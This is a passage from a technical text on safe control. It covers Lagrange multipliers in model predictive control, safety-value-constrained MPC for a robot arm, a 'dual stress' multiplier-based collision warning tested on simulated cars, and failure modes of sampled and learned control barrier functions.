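*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans over a short horizon, applies the first control, and then plans again. Each plan maximizes reward subject to the safety limits, so each limit at each future step has a multiplier that measures the rate at which the planned reward would increase if that limit were relaxed slightly.

Suppose the drone plans 0.5 units of time ahead with the reward −∫u dt. Until t = 0.5, no ground within this horizon is above the drone's height, so all multipliers are zero. From t = 0.5 to t = 1.5, the highest ground within the horizon is at its end, so the multiplier is an atom of weight 1 there. The weight is correct, but the location is an artefact of the horizon. After t = 1.5, the atom stays at the summit. If the controller used the exact value function as a final reward, the multipliers on the limit would be zero until the summit came within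 the horizon, but the costate would be 1 from the start.

A controller that plans over a short horizon can also miss danger beyond it. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) require each plan to end in a state that is safe according to the safety value function. If that function is exact, a safe plan always exists at the next step. They simulated a seven-joint robot arm that had to carry a heavy load around an obstacle with reduced motor torque. They ran each method from 100 random starts, with time steps of 0.04 seconds.

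| Horizon, in steps | MPC with safety value | Plain MPC | Plain MPC with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% safe | 53% | 80% |
| 8 | 81% | 70% | 83% |
| 10 | 84% | 81% | 88% |
| 12 | 84% | 83% | 90% |
| 15 | 88% | 84% | 82% |

Planning with the safety value clearly beat plain MPC at short horizons. It was no safer overall than the filter, though it kept the arm farther from the obstacle. On the real arm, the safety rates were 80%, 30% and 40%, but each method had only ten trials.

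The network that approximated W caused much of the remaining trouble. In 72 of the 83 failures, the plan stopped satisfying the learned safety condition before the arm hit the obstacle. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues explain that the network's output can change rapidly, which makes it hard for a gradient-based solver to satisfy the condition. A larger margin sometimes made the solver less stable. A multiplier from such a solver may not be a shadow price, because the KKT conditions may not hold where the solver stops.

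### Multipliers as a warning signal

A monitor can reuse the multipliers that an MPC solver already computes. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) adds up the multipliers on all obstacles over the horizon, with less weight on later steps. The monitor raises an alarm when this sum, called dual stress, exceeds a threshold.

The test used a simulated one-tenth-scale car crossing the paths of six others. The controller planned with a simple model, while the simulator included tyre slip and a steering lag. For comparison, the team built 15 detectors based on predicted distance, time to collision and required braking, and set their thresholds on 500 scenarios, allowing false alarms in up to 10% of the harmless ones. The team fixed its hypotheses before running 2,000 new scenarios. In 309 of these, the car crashed even though braking after the start could still have prevented the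 collision.

| Timely warning from | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Dual stress only | 85 |
| Distance detectors only | 18 |
| Both | 128 |
| Neither | 78 |

Dual stress gave a timely warning in 69% of these collisions, and the 15 detectors together did so in 47%. The team reran the 85 cases that only dual stress had caught, with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided a collision in 82 of them. They didn't test braking at other times, so it is unclear how much the timing of the alarm mattered.

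In a separate test of six paired runs, another car cut in along the same path, once with a free lane beside the controlled car and once with that lane blocked. In every pair, dual stress was zero with the lane free and about 14 with it blocked. Distance alone can't distinguish these cases. But the alarm needs about a second of observation. At a junction, it came 0.9 seconds before the conflict when the crossing car drove at 1.5 m/s, and didn't come at all when the car drove faster than about 2 m/s. The distance detectors gave about four seconds' warning.

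Dual stress alone still caught 23% to 28% of the preventable collisions when the simulated car's mass, friction or motor strength changed. A sensor delay of 0.1 seconds tripled the number of preventable collisions and reduced the share caught to 20%. Adding noise and missing measurements to the delay reduced it to 17%.

The advantage may not come from pricing. The controller may violate a barrier condition by a slack s, with a penalty of 1,000·s², so stationarity in s makes every multiplier equal to 2,000·s. Dual stress is therefore a weighted sum of the violations in the controller's own plan, and a monitor could use the slack instead. Part of the gain may also come from better prediction, since the distance detectors assume that the car keeps its current velocity. Like ALaM's risk maps, the signal can be useful even if no one treats it as a price. *Predictive control barrier functions*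 (2021) uses slack directly, defining a barrier as the smallest weighted total slack that a plan needs.

Without slack, a multiplier may be a poor warning that the filter is running out of control authority. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) studies filters with one safety condition and several bounded actuators. As the multiplier rises, each actuator moves towards its bound and stays there once it reaches it, while the others supply the remaining correction. Suppose two equal actuators must together supply a correction of 2, and the filter minimises half the sum of their squared contributions. Each supplies 1, and the multiplier is 1. If the first can supply only 0.5, the second must supply 1.5, and the multiplier rises to 1.5. If 1.5 is the second actuator's limit, any larger required correction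 makes the problem infeasible.

The multiplier was still finite just before that. Autenrieb and colleagues instead give a direct test, which compares the required correction with the most that all the actuators can supply together. An engineer can monitor the difference as a margin, but passing the test now doesn't ensure that the system will pass it later.

### Sampled filters and learned barriers

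A filter that runs at intervals can fail with almost no warning. Suppose the drone's filter uses α = 10 and acts every 0.3 units of time. At t = 0.9 it raises the climb rate from 0 to 0.1, and κ is only 0.2. The drone holds this rate until t = 1.2 and ends up 0.33 underground. The filter then requires a climb rate of 4.9, which exceeds the maximum of 3, and the formula gives κ = 9.8. With α = 3, or with steps of 0.03, the drone stays above the ground because α times the step is below 1. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) handles the problem more generally by bounding how far the barrier condition can drift while the control is held.

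Alarm thresholds also depend on the time step. For a car braking towards an obstacle, Chahine and colleagues show that the multiplier is the gap between the desired and the safe acceleration. With their settings, the multiplier is 8 when the car is travelling at 3 m/s, is 0.4 metres from its minimum distance, and has a desired acceleration of zero. Halving the time step without adjusting the barrier's decay per step reduces the multiplier to zero, although the danger is the same.

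A learned barrier adds errors in scale and slope. Multiplying h by 10 doesn't change the safe set or, with the same α, the filtered action, but it divides κ by 10, so a threshold set for one trained barrier may be wrong for the next. An error in slope also changes the action. Suppose the learned barrier has the right value at t = 1, but L_g h is −2 instead of −1. The filter then commands a climb rate of 1 instead of the required 2. The drone goes underground while κ is 1 instead of 4, so an alarm based on κ is less likely to go off even though the filter is making a dangerous mistake.

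Such errors are most likely in states that the training data don't cover. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train the barrier to keep the system away from both unsafe and unfamiliar states. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes how a monitor can misrepresent safety outside the conditions it was designed for, and uses a family of filters with different degrees of caution. An alarm based on κ needs a separate check of this kind, because a low κ can mean either that the action is safe or that the barrier is wrong.
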